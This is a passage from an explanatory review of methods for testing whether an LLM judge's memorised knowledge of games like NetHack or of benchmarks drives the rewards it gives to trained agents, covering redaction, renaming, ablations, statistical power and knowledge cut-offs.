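When the agent is unfamiliar with the task, only the judge can contribute memory of it, so the judge's memory adds 14 − 10 = 4 points. When the judge is unfamiliar with the task, the reward contains no such memory, so the agent's familiarity adds 24 − 10 = 14 points. A team that tested only a familiar judge with a familiar agent would see a 30-point gain but couldn't tell how much came from each.

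The judge's memory adds 6 points with the familiar agent, slightly more than with the unfamiliar one, possibly because a reward for whole answers can only strengthen answers the agent sometimes gives, and a familiar agent gives remembered answers more often. The judge's memory could instead add less with the familiar agent if that agent is already close to a perfect score.

The coin toss is needed to find out whether the judge's feedback mattered, but not to compare the judges, because both judges' scores include any gain that training brings regardless of the reward. The familiar agent gains 24 points with the unfamiliar judge, but it would have gained 18 from coin tosses, so only 6 points depended on the content of the labels. The other 18 don't measure memory, since they could also come from existing skills or a better answer format.

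The random-reward baseline should give rewards about as often as the judge does, and the researchers should also report the untrained agent's score with a good prompt. With OLMo 3, for example, if a judge had kept the agent's score at 86% while random rewards lowered it to 32%, subtracting the baseline score would attribute a 54-point gain to the judge, even though the agent had not improved.

Filling all four cells is difficult because newly written problems are unfamiliar to both models, so comparing old problems with new ones changes both memories at once. Using a judge and an agent from the same family creates the same difficulty, because they probably learned from much of the same text. Training agents from scratch avoids this, so games like NetHack, where that can be done, are a good place to study the judge's memory. Those games still lack an unfamiliar judge, and removing identifying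 words from the prompt is one attempt to create one.

Another option is to teach the task to one copy of a model. Clay and colleagues did this with an agent, using a single AIME problem. Training a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the correct answer raised its accuracy from 3.9% to 26.6%. Reinforcement learning with the same right-or-wrong reward then raised the taught copy's accuracy to 85.9%, but the original's to only 10.2%. Researchers could prepare judges similarly by training one copy on a game's guide or a benchmark's answers and another on unrelated text of the same length. The two judges would then differ mainly in their knowledge of the task.

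The judges would also have to give the same kind of feedback in every cell. In a further test, Clay and colleagues used a language model to give the original agent partial credit for reaching any of five key steps in the solution. The agent's success rate on the problem rose to 92.2%. When Yue and Vance's judges accepted or rejected whole answers, they passed on little correct knowledge, but a judge that remembers a solution and rewards each step towards it might pass on much more.

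## How do prompt redaction and ablation test for prior knowledge?

Training one copy of a judge on a game's guide and another on unrelated text gives good control over what each copy knows, but it requires access to the model and a lot of work. It is cheaper to keep the same judge and change what it reads, or to change how its labels enter the reward. A label depends on three things:

label = f(observation, prompt, stored knowledge)

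The observation is what happened in the game, such as a message on the screen. The prompt is everything else the judge reads, including instructions, hints and the game's name. The stored knowledge is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

Redaction changes the prompt, and sometimes the wording of the observation, but not the weights. If a judge labels less accurately without the word "NetHack", the word probably helped it use stored knowledge. If its accuracy doesn't change, the task may not require that knowledge, or the judge may have recognised the game from other clues. An ablation can change any part of the process, including the weights.

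### One message at five degrees of redaction

The prompt for ONI, printed in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, includes the example message "You kill the goblin! Welcome to experience level 4". It also names NetHack and contains an instruction for the judge to favour a high score, for instance from killing monsters. The table uses invented rewordings to show how a researcher might redact this prompt. The first four changes are cumulative, while the rule change is applied to the full prompt.

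| Change | What the judge reads | What a fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove strategic hints | The name NetHack, no advice, the original message | The judge relied on the user's advice |
| Remove the title | "A game", the original message | The name helped the judge recall NetHack |
| Rename entities consistently | "You kill the bandit! Welcome to rank 4" | NetHack's own terms helped the judge |
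| Use meaningless symbols | "You k the x! Welcome to q 4" | The judge relied on ordinary word meanings |
| Change a rule | The name NetHack, the original message, and a rule that each new level costs points | Memory overrode the prompt |

Motif's zero-knowledge prompt removed only the hints. Removing the game's title as well would take more than one edit, because the judge's instructions mention NetHack in several places.

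Renaming is the most useful degree of redaction for separating environment knowledge from general knowledge. If a researcher replaces "goblin" with "bandit", common sense still leads to the right label, because both are enemies that a player would normally want to defeat. If the researcher replaced "goblin" with "shopkeeper", the sensible label might change, and the test would no longer measure memory. The new names also have to be consistent, because if a goblin is a bandit in one message and a wolf in the next, the judge may treat them as different events.

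Replacing words with meaningless symbols prevents a judge from using general knowledge as well as knowledge of NetHack. Nobody could tell from "You k the x!" whether something good has happened, so a judge's failure on such text is not evidence that it relied on a NetHack guide.

The choice of replacement names also matters. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus in a vault game, where the player opens locked doors by searching for keys or by building a machine that supplies them. The researchers drew new names for the objects in every game so that any leftover associations would average out. They ran 40 games with each of three naming schemes, using identical worlds. Claude solved 26 with single letters, 24 with pronounceable nonsense words such as "mifkand", and none with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r".

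With the random strings, Claude lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist. With the nonsense words, it invented rules, such as that a "wardbane" could destroy a "rune-sphere". The nonsense words weren't entirely meaningless, since one published example, "varmkey", ends in "key".

Because the game was new, a loss of prior knowledge about it is unlikely to explain the drop from 26 to 0. A researcher who used random strings in NetHack might see the same drop and wrongly conclude that the judge had been relying on a memorized guide.

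Training might reduce this drawback. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes training a planner on problems in which arbitrary names sometimes replace those of actions and objects. The probability of replacement rises steadily from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. A judge could be trained in the same way on games unrelated to the test, though this would change the judge as well as the prompt.

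### When memory gives the wrong label

Under the other degrees of redaction, a judge may give the same label whether it relies on memory or common sense, but changing a rule separates the two. If the prompt says that each new level loses the player points, a judge that follows its memory of NetHack will call the goblin message good, while one that follows the prompt will call it bad. Keeping the game's name in the prompt helps here, because the test is meant to trigger the memory and show whether it overrides the prompt. Eldrow, the altered version of Wordle, was a test of this kind.

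Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran the closest experiment on judges of written answers. They gave thirteen models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade the candidate by the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, so that a false candidate counted as correct if it matched. The new reference was either another answer of the same general type from the same question set (a "random" swap) or a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5 (a "plausible" swap).

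The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions. Half of the candidates matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Before random swap | After random swap | Before plausible swap | After plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
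| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Accuracy fell most when a candidate matched the swapped reference and the judge rejected it anyway. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judges could follow a changed reference. They took questions that a judge had answered wrong and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges therefore seem to have resisted references that contradicted the answers they would have given, rather than changed references in general.

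The plausible swaps are better evidence about factual memory than the random ones. A random swap can produce an absurd reference, such as someone who never played football as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper, and a judge can reject that without having memorized the right answer. GPT-4o still lost 22 points on the plausible swaps.

In Krumdick and colleagues' study, by contrast, the judges often followed a wrong reference even when the answer they were grading was correct, perhaps because they had less stored knowledge about the questions, most of which were new.

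Changing a rule in the prompt tests whether a judge's memory overrides the prompt. A judge that has learned the usual rule can still follow the new one, so GPT-5's small losses don't mean it had learned less science. The same judge might rely heavily on its memory whenever the prompt doesn't contradict it.

Researchers can also alter the environment itself. *WATERFALL* (2026) tests reward-writing judges in environments with randomised layouts and very little descriptive text. In one environment, the agent has to find a key, unlock a second chamber and fetch an artefact that defeats a rotating guardian. Randomising the layout and removing description make it less likely that a good result comes from a remembered reward. To measure how much memory would have helped, researchers also need a run in the familiar version.

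### What each ablation isolates

| Ablation | What it isolates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the request to recall the game | The effect of writing out knowledge before labelling | The judge can use the knowledge without writing it out |
| Use a judge that doesn't know the game | Everything that knowledge of the game contributes | The new judge may be weaker in other ways |
| Shuffle the labels | Everything the labels tell the agent | Removes understanding as well as memory |
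| Keep only the non-language parts of the reward | What counts and other bonuses achieve alone | Removes understanding as well as memory |
| Make the judge unlearn the game | The stored knowledge itself | Unlearning may be incomplete or damage other abilities |

Asking the judge to recall the game can affect its label because it reads its own answer before choosing. But it may not use what it recalls. In one response that Klissarov and colleagues published from Motif, the judge stated how to win NetHack and then concluded that neither message gave any information about progress. Removing the request also shortens the judge's reasoning, so a fair comparison would replace it with an equally long request about something irrelevant.

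It is hard to find a judge that doesn't know the game but has the same general ability as the original judge, which was the problem with using FLAN-T5. A model whose training data ended before the game came out would be a better choice, if it performed as well as the original judge on unrelated games.

To shuffle the labels, the researcher randomly reassigns them among the pairs of messages. The number of ties and the rest of the training process stay the same, but the labels no longer contain information about the messages. The reward model should then give all messages nearly equal scores. Motif, however, rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1, which would magnify the small random differences that remain. The agent would receive a full-sized reward for arbitrary messages, and because Motif divides rewards by message counts, it would still gain by looking for new ones. Some improvement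 is therefore possible even with shuffled labels, as it was with random rewards for language-model agents.

A further control keeps only the non-language parts of the reward by giving every message the same value, as Klissarov and colleagues did when they tested Motif's counts alone. If the agent does much better with the judge's labels than in either control, the labels contain useful information. Neither control shows whether the judge got that information from a NetHack guide or from understanding the message itself.

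Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model forget particular material. Unlike redaction, it targets the stored knowledge, so the prompt can stay the same. But it may teach the model to avoid talking about NetHack without erasing what it knows, or it may damage the model's understanding of dungeon games in general. Testing a second copy of the model that has unlearned a different game would show how much harm the procedure itself does.

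Researchers can also keep the model's prior knowledge and remove the learning that follows. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* does this for a model that writes programs describing how an environment works. In a grid world with lava, agents won 8% of games when they planned with the model's first program and 83% when they planned with the program after full refinement against data. In a task called Block, the figures were 49% and 60%. Recall alone was evidently not enough in the lava world, but it may explain much of the success in Block, where 8 of 10 runs arrived at rules that the task description had left out. The paper doesn't count this as learning, because the model may have favoured those rules from the start.

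### Players, planners and explainers

Several other redaction experiments tested models in different roles. They help show which designs work, but a model that needs familiar names to choose a move might not need them to recognise a good result.

*TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three small language models as players of 23 Atari games converted into text, with five runs of 1,000 steps in each setting. In the "obscured" condition, a script replaced nouns such as "ghost", "paddle" and "asteroid" with the word "item".

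This condition leaves in clues to the game's identity and also removes information the player needs. The prompt still began with a summary of the game, its goals and the legal moves, which gave the models plenty of information to recognise it. But if a ball and a paddle are both called "item", the player can no longer tell them apart. Giving each object its own neutral name would have avoided this second problem.

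The models also played poorly to begin with, scoring below 10% of human performance in more than 90% of the settings tested, so their scores had little room to fall. Li and colleagues show the effect of obscuring only in charts that compare individual games. Adding knowledge had a clearer effect. A summary of the manual or an extract from an expert's game more than doubled scores on average, so the models either lacked this knowledge or couldn't use it without help.

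*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that explain an agent's failures. In Lunar Lander, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 each explained 44 failed landings from a record of the agent's last steps. The researchers then removed the name "Lunar Lander" from the prompt, reversed the order of the numbers that describe the spacecraft, and collected another 132 explanations.

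Explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while those by DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. Most other ratings, such as helpfulness and conciseness, stayed about the same or improved, so a researcher who looked only at overall quality could have missed the drop in correctness.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think the results are consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 using memorized knowledge of the standard environment. They add that the differences were modest and that their changes may not have fully suppressed prior knowledge. They changed the name and the number order together, so either could have produced the effect. The cause is also harder to identify because GPT-5 rated all the explanations, including its own, although one of the researchers reviewed the ratings by hand.

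*Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models alone and as helpers to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. When the planner got stuck, the language model chose an action or suggested an intermediate state to aim for. A classical planner treats action names as arbitrary labels, so renaming doesn't affect it. The Blocks domain, in which a robot stacks blocks, and the Logistics domain, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, used ordinary names. Mystery, a delivery puzzle with limited fuel, used random words.

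| Method | Blocks | Logistics | Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 26/50 | 17/42 | 15/30 |
| Planner, with problems split into parts | 40/50 | 42/42 | 15/30 |
| The same, with suggested intermediate states | 49/50 | 42/42 | 15/30 |
| GPT-5 alone | 50/50 | 9/42 | 0/30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 35/50 | 13/42 | 0/30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 46/50 | 3/42 | 0/30 |

The language model's suggestions helped in Blocks but added nothing in Mystery. The names are a likely reason, but Yu and colleagues didn't run the Mystery problems with meaningful names. Some of the failure in Mystery could also come from the difficulty of the problems. The language models alone solved only 7 to 31% of the problems in Logistics, another delivery puzzle, even though it uses ordinary names.

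The Mystery result doesn't distinguish hidden memorisation from general knowledge about trucks and packages, though Yu and colleagues also present it as evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised solutions to the familiar problems would fail when the names no longer matched, and so would a model relying on general knowledge.

### Fictional names for real facts

*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses renaming to better measure how well agents keep track of facts they read during a long research task. In an early trial, models scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 without access to those facts, apparently because they knew the answers from pretraining.

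The researchers then had a language model list the people, organisations, methods, numbers and years in each task and invent a replacement for each. A script applied the same replacements to the questions, answers and documents. Afterwards, models without the facts averaged 0.113, while models given all the facts as notes averaged 0.808.

The 0.808 shows that the fictional tasks were still clear enough to solve. Without it, the low score could mean that the renaming made the questions confusing. TextAtari's obscured condition has no comparable check.

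The fictional names can't explain the whole fall. Xu and colleagues also changed other parts of their process, and they kept only tasks on which a model without the facts scored 0.5 or less, which lowers the average by itself. The experiment tested models that answer questions, but the method would also suit judges. A researcher could replace all the creatures, places and objects in a game's messages with new ones, then check that the judge can still label the messages well when given a short list of facts about the replacements.

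### How much of a fall is recognition?

Renaming can lower a judge's accuracy by stopping it from recognising the game or by making the text harder to understand. Comparing a famous game with a new one helps to separate these effects. The accuracies below are invented, for a case where every pair of messages has one correct choice and the judge can't have seen the new game.

| Game | Original names | New names | Fall |
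|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 84% | 70% | 14 points |
| New | 71% | 69% | 2 points |

The judge has no memories of the new game to lose, so the 2-point fall there estimates the cost in clarity. In the famous game, the fall includes the same cost plus the loss of recognition. The estimate for recognition is therefore:

(84 − 70) − (71 − 69) = 12 points

This only works if renaming reduces clarity equally in both games. Suppose the famous game has more complicated messages, and renaming makes them 6 points harder to label even for a judge that has never seen the game. Recognition would then account for only 8 points. Asking people who know neither game to label both versions would give a rough check. So would simple comprehension questions, such as whether the player has just defeated an enemy.

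The estimate for recognition also depends on whether renaming is assumed to reduce clarity by the same number of points in both games or by the same proportion. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge was 21 points above chance in the new game and kept 19 of them after renaming, or about 90%. If renaming also preserved 90% of the 34 points above chance in the famous game, the loss of clarity alone would lower accuracy there to about 81%. Recognition would then account for the remaining fall to 70%, which is about 11 points instead of 12.

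The number of labels matters more. If each of the four percentages comes from 1,000 separate pairs, the 95% margin of error on the 12-point effect is about 5.4 points. With 200 pairs each, it is about 12 points, so chance could explain the whole effect. Using the same pairs before and after renaming usually narrows the margin.

The 12 points measure only how much the original names helped the judge use its memory. If the judge still recognises the famous game after renaming, part of its remaining 70% may also come from memory, and 12 points would then underestimate memory's total contribution.

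### Why the agent has to be trained again

A less accurate judge doesn't necessarily train a worse agent. Suppose the judge's mistakes after renaming are spread evenly over all kinds of messages. Before renaming, it preferred the better message 84% of the time, which gives a score difference of ln(0.84 / 0.16) = 1.66 under the Bradley–Terry method. At 70% after renaming, the difference is ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85. The better message still has the higher score, and rescaling as in Motif would restore much of the difference. With enough labels, the agent might learn almost as well as before.

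Now suppose all the new mistakes concern staircases. If 14% of the pairs involve a staircase, and the judge goes from labelling them all correctly to labelling them all wrongly, accuracy falls by the same 14 points. But the reward now discourages the agent from taking the stairs, so it may never leave the first level. A few concentrated mistakes can matter a lot, as Yue and Vance found when they changed twelve verdicts about former states.

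The researcher therefore has to train a new reward model and a new agent on the labels the judge gives after reading the redacted text. Only the judge should read that text. After the judge compares two renamed messages, the researcher attaches its label to the original messages, so that the reward model and the agent receive the same kind of input as before. Otherwise the renaming could affect the agent directly, for example by changing which messages the reward model treats as similar.

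The comparison needs several runs for each of four groups of agents, trained with original or redacted labels in either the famous game or the new one. Suppose redaction lowers the agents' success from 60% to 58% in the famous game and from 50% to 48% in the new one. The same subtraction gives (60 − 58) − (50 − 48) = 0, so recognition would have improved the judge's labels by 12 points without measurably improving the agents' success.

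## Why can a redaction test give the wrong answer?

After redaction, a judge may keep labelling well because it still recognises the game, or label worse because the new wording is harder to understand. Either result can mislead a researcher about how much the judge relied on memory.

### Recognising a puzzle without its names

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on eight planning domains. A domain is a family of problems with the same rules, such as Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers generated 45 new problems per domain and used a program to check whether each model's plan worked. Then they replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties with random strings, which left the rules and possible solutions unchanged, and tested the models again.

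Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems with the original names and 231 with random strings. Its written reasoning showed that it often worked out which domain it was in, so the small drop doesn't mean that it hardly used what it knew about these domains. For example, random strings can hide the word "push", but the rules still describe something that moves boxes around a grid.

| Domain | Did Gemini identify it? | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings |
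|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34/45 | 31/45 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25/45 | 18/45 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15/45 | 14/45 |
| Transport | Yes | 30/45 | 34/45 |
| Childsnack | No | 44/45 | 40/45 |
| Miconic | No | 36/45 | 35/45 |
| Rovers | No | 16/45 | 15/45 |
| Spanner | No | 45/45 | 44/45 |

Corrêa and colleagues reply that recognition can't explain everything, because Gemini lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 problems in the domains it never identified. In the table, Gemini lost seven problems in total in the domains it identified and seven in the others. This gives their reply some further support, because the losses should have been smaller in the domains it recognised if recognition had been protecting its score.

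These numbers are small, though, and each model attempted each problem only once. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner problems with random strings than with the original names, so differences of a few problems mean little. A "No" in the table means only that Gemini didn't identify the domain in its reasoning. It may still have used a familiar method without naming its source.

When the names were random, GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved problems to none. It may have depended heavily on the names, but it was already close to failing, so a little extra difficulty could have caused the drop. GPT-5, a stronger model, fell from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning with random names, sometimes until it reached its length limit, so part of its success came from the extra reasoning. A judge that has to answer briefly might lose more performance.

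Stronger models are probably better both at recognising a disguised game and at judging it without recognising it. Either ability can keep the labels good, so stable labels from a strong judge are weak evidence about whether it relied on memory, unless the researcher also measures recognition.

### Companies behind the mask

Finance researchers often test whether a language model can predict share prices from old news, but the model may remember what happened next. One early remedy was to hide which company the news was about. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced company names with "Blahblahblah". Their program found a name or product to replace in 100,401 of 129,431 headlines collected from the web, and left the other 22% unchanged.

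*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) hid much more, including people, dates and price moves, and then tested whether models could still identify the companies. For each of 400 masked texts, a model chose among four companies from the same sector, with similar size and amounts of news coverage. A guess based only on news coverage would score 36% if the wrong companies were picked at random, compared with 28% when they were matched this way.

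The researchers decided in advance that a score above 40% would mean the masking had failed. The commercial models scored between 62% and 74%. An open model scored 32%, close enough to 28% that the difference could be due to chance.

Recognising a company is different from remembering what its shares did. The commercial model that recognised the most companies ranked the day's price moves about equally well with and without the names, with average correlations of 0.029 and 0.026. Dehkordi and colleagues take this as a sign that recognition didn't drive its predictions, though they add that it isn't a test of memorisation. The sign is weak because showing the names adds little information if the model can already identify most of the companies without them. The same problem arises when a judge labels equally well with and without the word "NetHack".

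The same kind of test could measure whether a judge recognises a game. A researcher would show the judge redacted messages and ask it to choose from four similar dungeon games, in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't prompt it to recognise the game while labelling. This could overestimate recognition, because a judge might pick NetHack from the list without having thought of it while labelling. Asking for the name without a list could underestimate recognition, because a judge may be unable to name a game whose conventions it still knows.

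The abstract of a talk by William Mullins, published by the Universidad de Chile, describes a stricter method called entity neutering. A language model hides names and rewords an article repeatedly until another model can't tell which company it is about. In a sample of more than 500,000 articles, models then identified the company no more often than chance. When the models couldn't identify the company, the reworded article received the same sentiment as the original more than 90% of the time.

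A model's failure to identify the company in a redacted text doesn't prove that memory had no effect. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that any such test gives only a lower bound on what a model remembers. Naming the company shows that the model recognised it, but a model that doesn't name it might still have recalled it if asked a different question. It therefore isn't enough to keep only the texts that the model failed to identify. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu's finding that neither masking nor telling a model to respect a historical date prevented recall.

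### Worse results without any lost memory

A redaction test can also make it look as if a model remembered the answers when it didn't. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the chance of a credit downgrade within a year. Its estimates were less accurate when the researchers hid names, numbers and other details. But the model is unlikely to have known the outcomes, because the calls and the downgrades both came after its knowledge cut-off.

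They think the hidden details helped the model interpret the rest of the text. A struggling retail chain that lays off 10,000 people is probably in deeper trouble, whereas a profitable technology company that does the same may just be controlling its costs. After masking, both become an unnamed firm laying off an unstated number of people.

Wu and colleagues also had the model quote the passage behind each of ten risk ratings. They attribute about 41% of the lost accuracy to the model citing different evidence or none, and about 59% to it reading the same passage differently. A judge could make either kind of mistake with a redacted game message.

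However, a model may know that a shop chain is struggling because it read about the chain during training. Testing after the cut-off makes it unlikely that the model remembered the downgrade, but it could still have remembered the company. In the terms used for judges, such a test mostly rules out benchmark knowledge but not environment knowledge. A set of NetHack games recorded after the cut-off would have the same limitation, since the judge could still have read guides to the game.

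Planning experiments show that the two explanations are hard to separate when the puzzle is famous. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gave Qwen 2.5 72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the action and property names with meaningless text each time.

| Names replaced | Problems solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
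| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole fall to the names becoming harder to interpret. The problems themselves didn't become harder, because each kept the same rules and the same shortest solution. But the original names may also have helped Qwen recognise Blocksworld and recall how people usually solve it, and the experiment can't separate this effect from ordinary understanding of the words.

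Recognition could even have lowered the score. The checking program rejected any action name that wasn't in the renamed version, so if Qwen recognised the puzzle and wrote the original name "stack", its plan failed.

### Telling lost meaning from lost memory

One useful control is to check whether the model still understands the renamed text. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) replaced Blocksworld's names with nonsense. Performance collapsed when models had to write a plan directly, but they did about as well as before when they only had to translate the description into a formal language, which a conventional program then used to find the plan.

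Confusing text is probably not the main reason the direct plans failed, because a model that couldn't follow the description would also have struggled to translate it. Huang and colleagues take the collapse as a sign of some memorisation. But common sense about blocks, such as knowing that you can't lift one with another on top, would also help a model plan even if it had never seen Blocksworld.

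An easy comprehension check can also be too reassuring. When Huang and colleagues added a one-sentence condition to each renamed problem, such as a limit on the height of the stacks, the success of the translation method fell by at least two thirds. A comprehension check for a judge should therefore be about as hard as the labelling.

Researchers can also restore the details they removed, one kind at a time. When Wu and colleagues did this with four kinds, restoring numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of the lost accuracy than restoring places or other details, but no single kind recovered all of it.

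For a judge, the most informative version would probably compare two glossaries. Suppose the redacted messages call a newt a "mifkand". One glossary explains that a mifkand is a small, weak, hostile animal. The other adds that it is a newt in NetHack. With invented figures, the results might be:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Redacted messages | 60% |
| Redacted messages and ordinary meanings | 72% |
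| Redacted messages, ordinary meanings and NetHack names | 74% |

Here, restoring the ordinary meanings recovers 12 points and restoring the NetHack names recovers only 2 more, so most of the drop after redaction came from lost meaning. If the figures were 60%, 62% and 74%, knowledge of NetHack would be the better explanation. The first glossary must not reveal that the game is NetHack, so the researcher should repeat the recognition test with that glossary included. The two glossaries should also be the same length, since extra text can affect a judge.

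Another option is to use replacements that keep the meaning, such as "bandit" for "goblin". *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes taking such replacements from another text. If they came from another game, the judge might recognise that game and apply its rules instead.

### Several prompts and several training runs

Even when a researcher chooses the new names carefully, they are only one of many possible sets. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes training one language model to invent names that make another model plan badly, although the problem stays formally identical. A researcher could pick unhelpful names by accident.

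Rewording a prompt can change the result even when it hides nothing, as Motif's reworded prompt showed. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a collection of video games for testing language models, compares prompts written by two equally capable graduate students. Scores from these carefully tuned prompts could differ by more than one standard deviation. An experiment therefore needs several redacted prompts and, for comparison, several reworded prompts that keep the game's name.

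A redaction test also needs several agents trained for each prompt, because training depends on random choices, which are set by a number called a seed. In a separate part of their study, Debnath and colleagues trained a small network to predict how difficult planning problems were. On Blocksworld, the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty averaged 0.29 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a single seed could have made the network look useless or fairly good.

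More seeds can't make up for having too few prompts. If each prompt has the same number of agents, the standard error of the average success rate is roughly:

standard error = √(P² / number of prompts + S² / total number of agents)

Suppose the standard deviation is 6 points between prompts and 8 points between seeds. If a researcher trains 20 agents with one redacted prompt, the standard error is √(36 + 64/20), or about 6.3 points. Training four agents with each of five redacted prompts also takes 20 runs, but reduces the standard error to √(36/5 + 64/20), or about 3.2 points.

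### When "no difference" is a finding

A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be large. *lmgame-Bench* tested whether models had memorised the script of Ace Attorney, a courtroom game in which the player exposes contradictions in testimony. It had 11 models write out parts of two cases from memory and measured how closely the results resembled the real script. Models whose versions were closer to the script also tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77 for all 11 models and 0.87 for a group of six.

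The developers then replaced the names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", paraphrased the background and the main contradictions, told the models to forget the game, and required detailed reasoning. The correlation between script similarity and game score was now 0.62, with a p-value of 0.19. They concluded that the correlation had disappeared and that their changes had worked.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The p-value corresponds to a sample of six models, and with so few, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 runs from about −0.39 to 0.95, which includes both zero and the 0.87 from before the changes. The original correlation isn't clear evidence of memorisation either, because more capable models may both remember more text and play better.

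To show that redaction makes no important difference, a researcher has to state beforehand how large a difference would be important. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points of agent success, and success varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. For simplicity, suppose also that the choice of prompt adds no variation. With five agents trained on original labels and five on redacted ones, the researcher finds that redaction lowers average success by 1 point. The standard error of this difference is:

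10 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 6.3 points

The 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 11. An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference, although redaction could have lowered the agents' performance by far more than 5 points. A standard equivalence test supports "no important difference" only if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin of −5 to +5.

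If redaction has no effect, the researcher needs about 70 agents per group for an 80% chance of passing this test. With 70 agents per group and the same observed loss of 1 point, the interval would run from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.8, which is within the margin. If success varied by only 5 points between runs, about 18 agents per group would be enough. A wider margin would also reduce the number of agents needed, but the result would then rule out only larger effects.

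The same problem arises when researchers use material from after the knowledge cut-off as a small extra check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this comparison can miss a substantial effect of memory when the later sample is small. They argue that a later sample large enough to be informative should be the main test.

Even a large experiment can fail to detect a real difference. Dehkordi and colleagues trained an older model as a comparison, but its outputs were nearly constant, so they reported the comparison as uninformative rather than as evidence of no effect. A researcher testing redaction could check for this problem by reversing some of the judge's labels and training agents on the altered set. If even a large share of wrong labels doesn't lower the agents' success, the experiment can't show that redaction is harmless.

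## What can be shown when the judge's training data are undisclosed?

Redaction tests change what a judge reads, but they can't show what it learned in training. Searching the training data for the game or benchmark would be a more direct check, but the developers of most leading models don't publish those data, so other researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can look at the model's stated knowledge cut-off, ask it about the game or benchmark, have it continue a text from memory, or run statistical tests of whether a text was in its training data.

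Even proof that a judge's training data included a NetHack guide would show only that memory of the guide could have affected the judge's labels, since the judge may have retained nothing from it.

### What a cut-off date can show

A cut-off date is most useful when the environment is newer than the judge, as Ma and colleagues argued for Eureka's test tasks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers don't intend these dates as a guarantee that training and test material are separate. The true cut-off can be a few months later than the stated one. The release date of that exact version of the model is a safer limit, because the model can't have been trained on anything written afterwards. Even then, the developer may have added newer information to the standing instructions that the model is given before every question.

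If the environment is older than the cut-off, the date shows very little. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. To measure knowledge, they used 1,340 facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. The models chose among three or four possible answers, so guessing would give about 27%.

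Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, although its stated cut-off is December 2023. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests knowledge of recent events, puts the model's likely cut-off at October 2023. Llama apparently learned about events from a period whose economic figures it couldn't reproduce. A judge could likewise be able to reproduce a game's rules but not a benchmark published in the same month.

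### Asking the judge what it knows

Qian and colleagues also had the models choose both an answer and a statement that they knew it or were guessing. The table compares these statements with the models' accuracy when they gave only an answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
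| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

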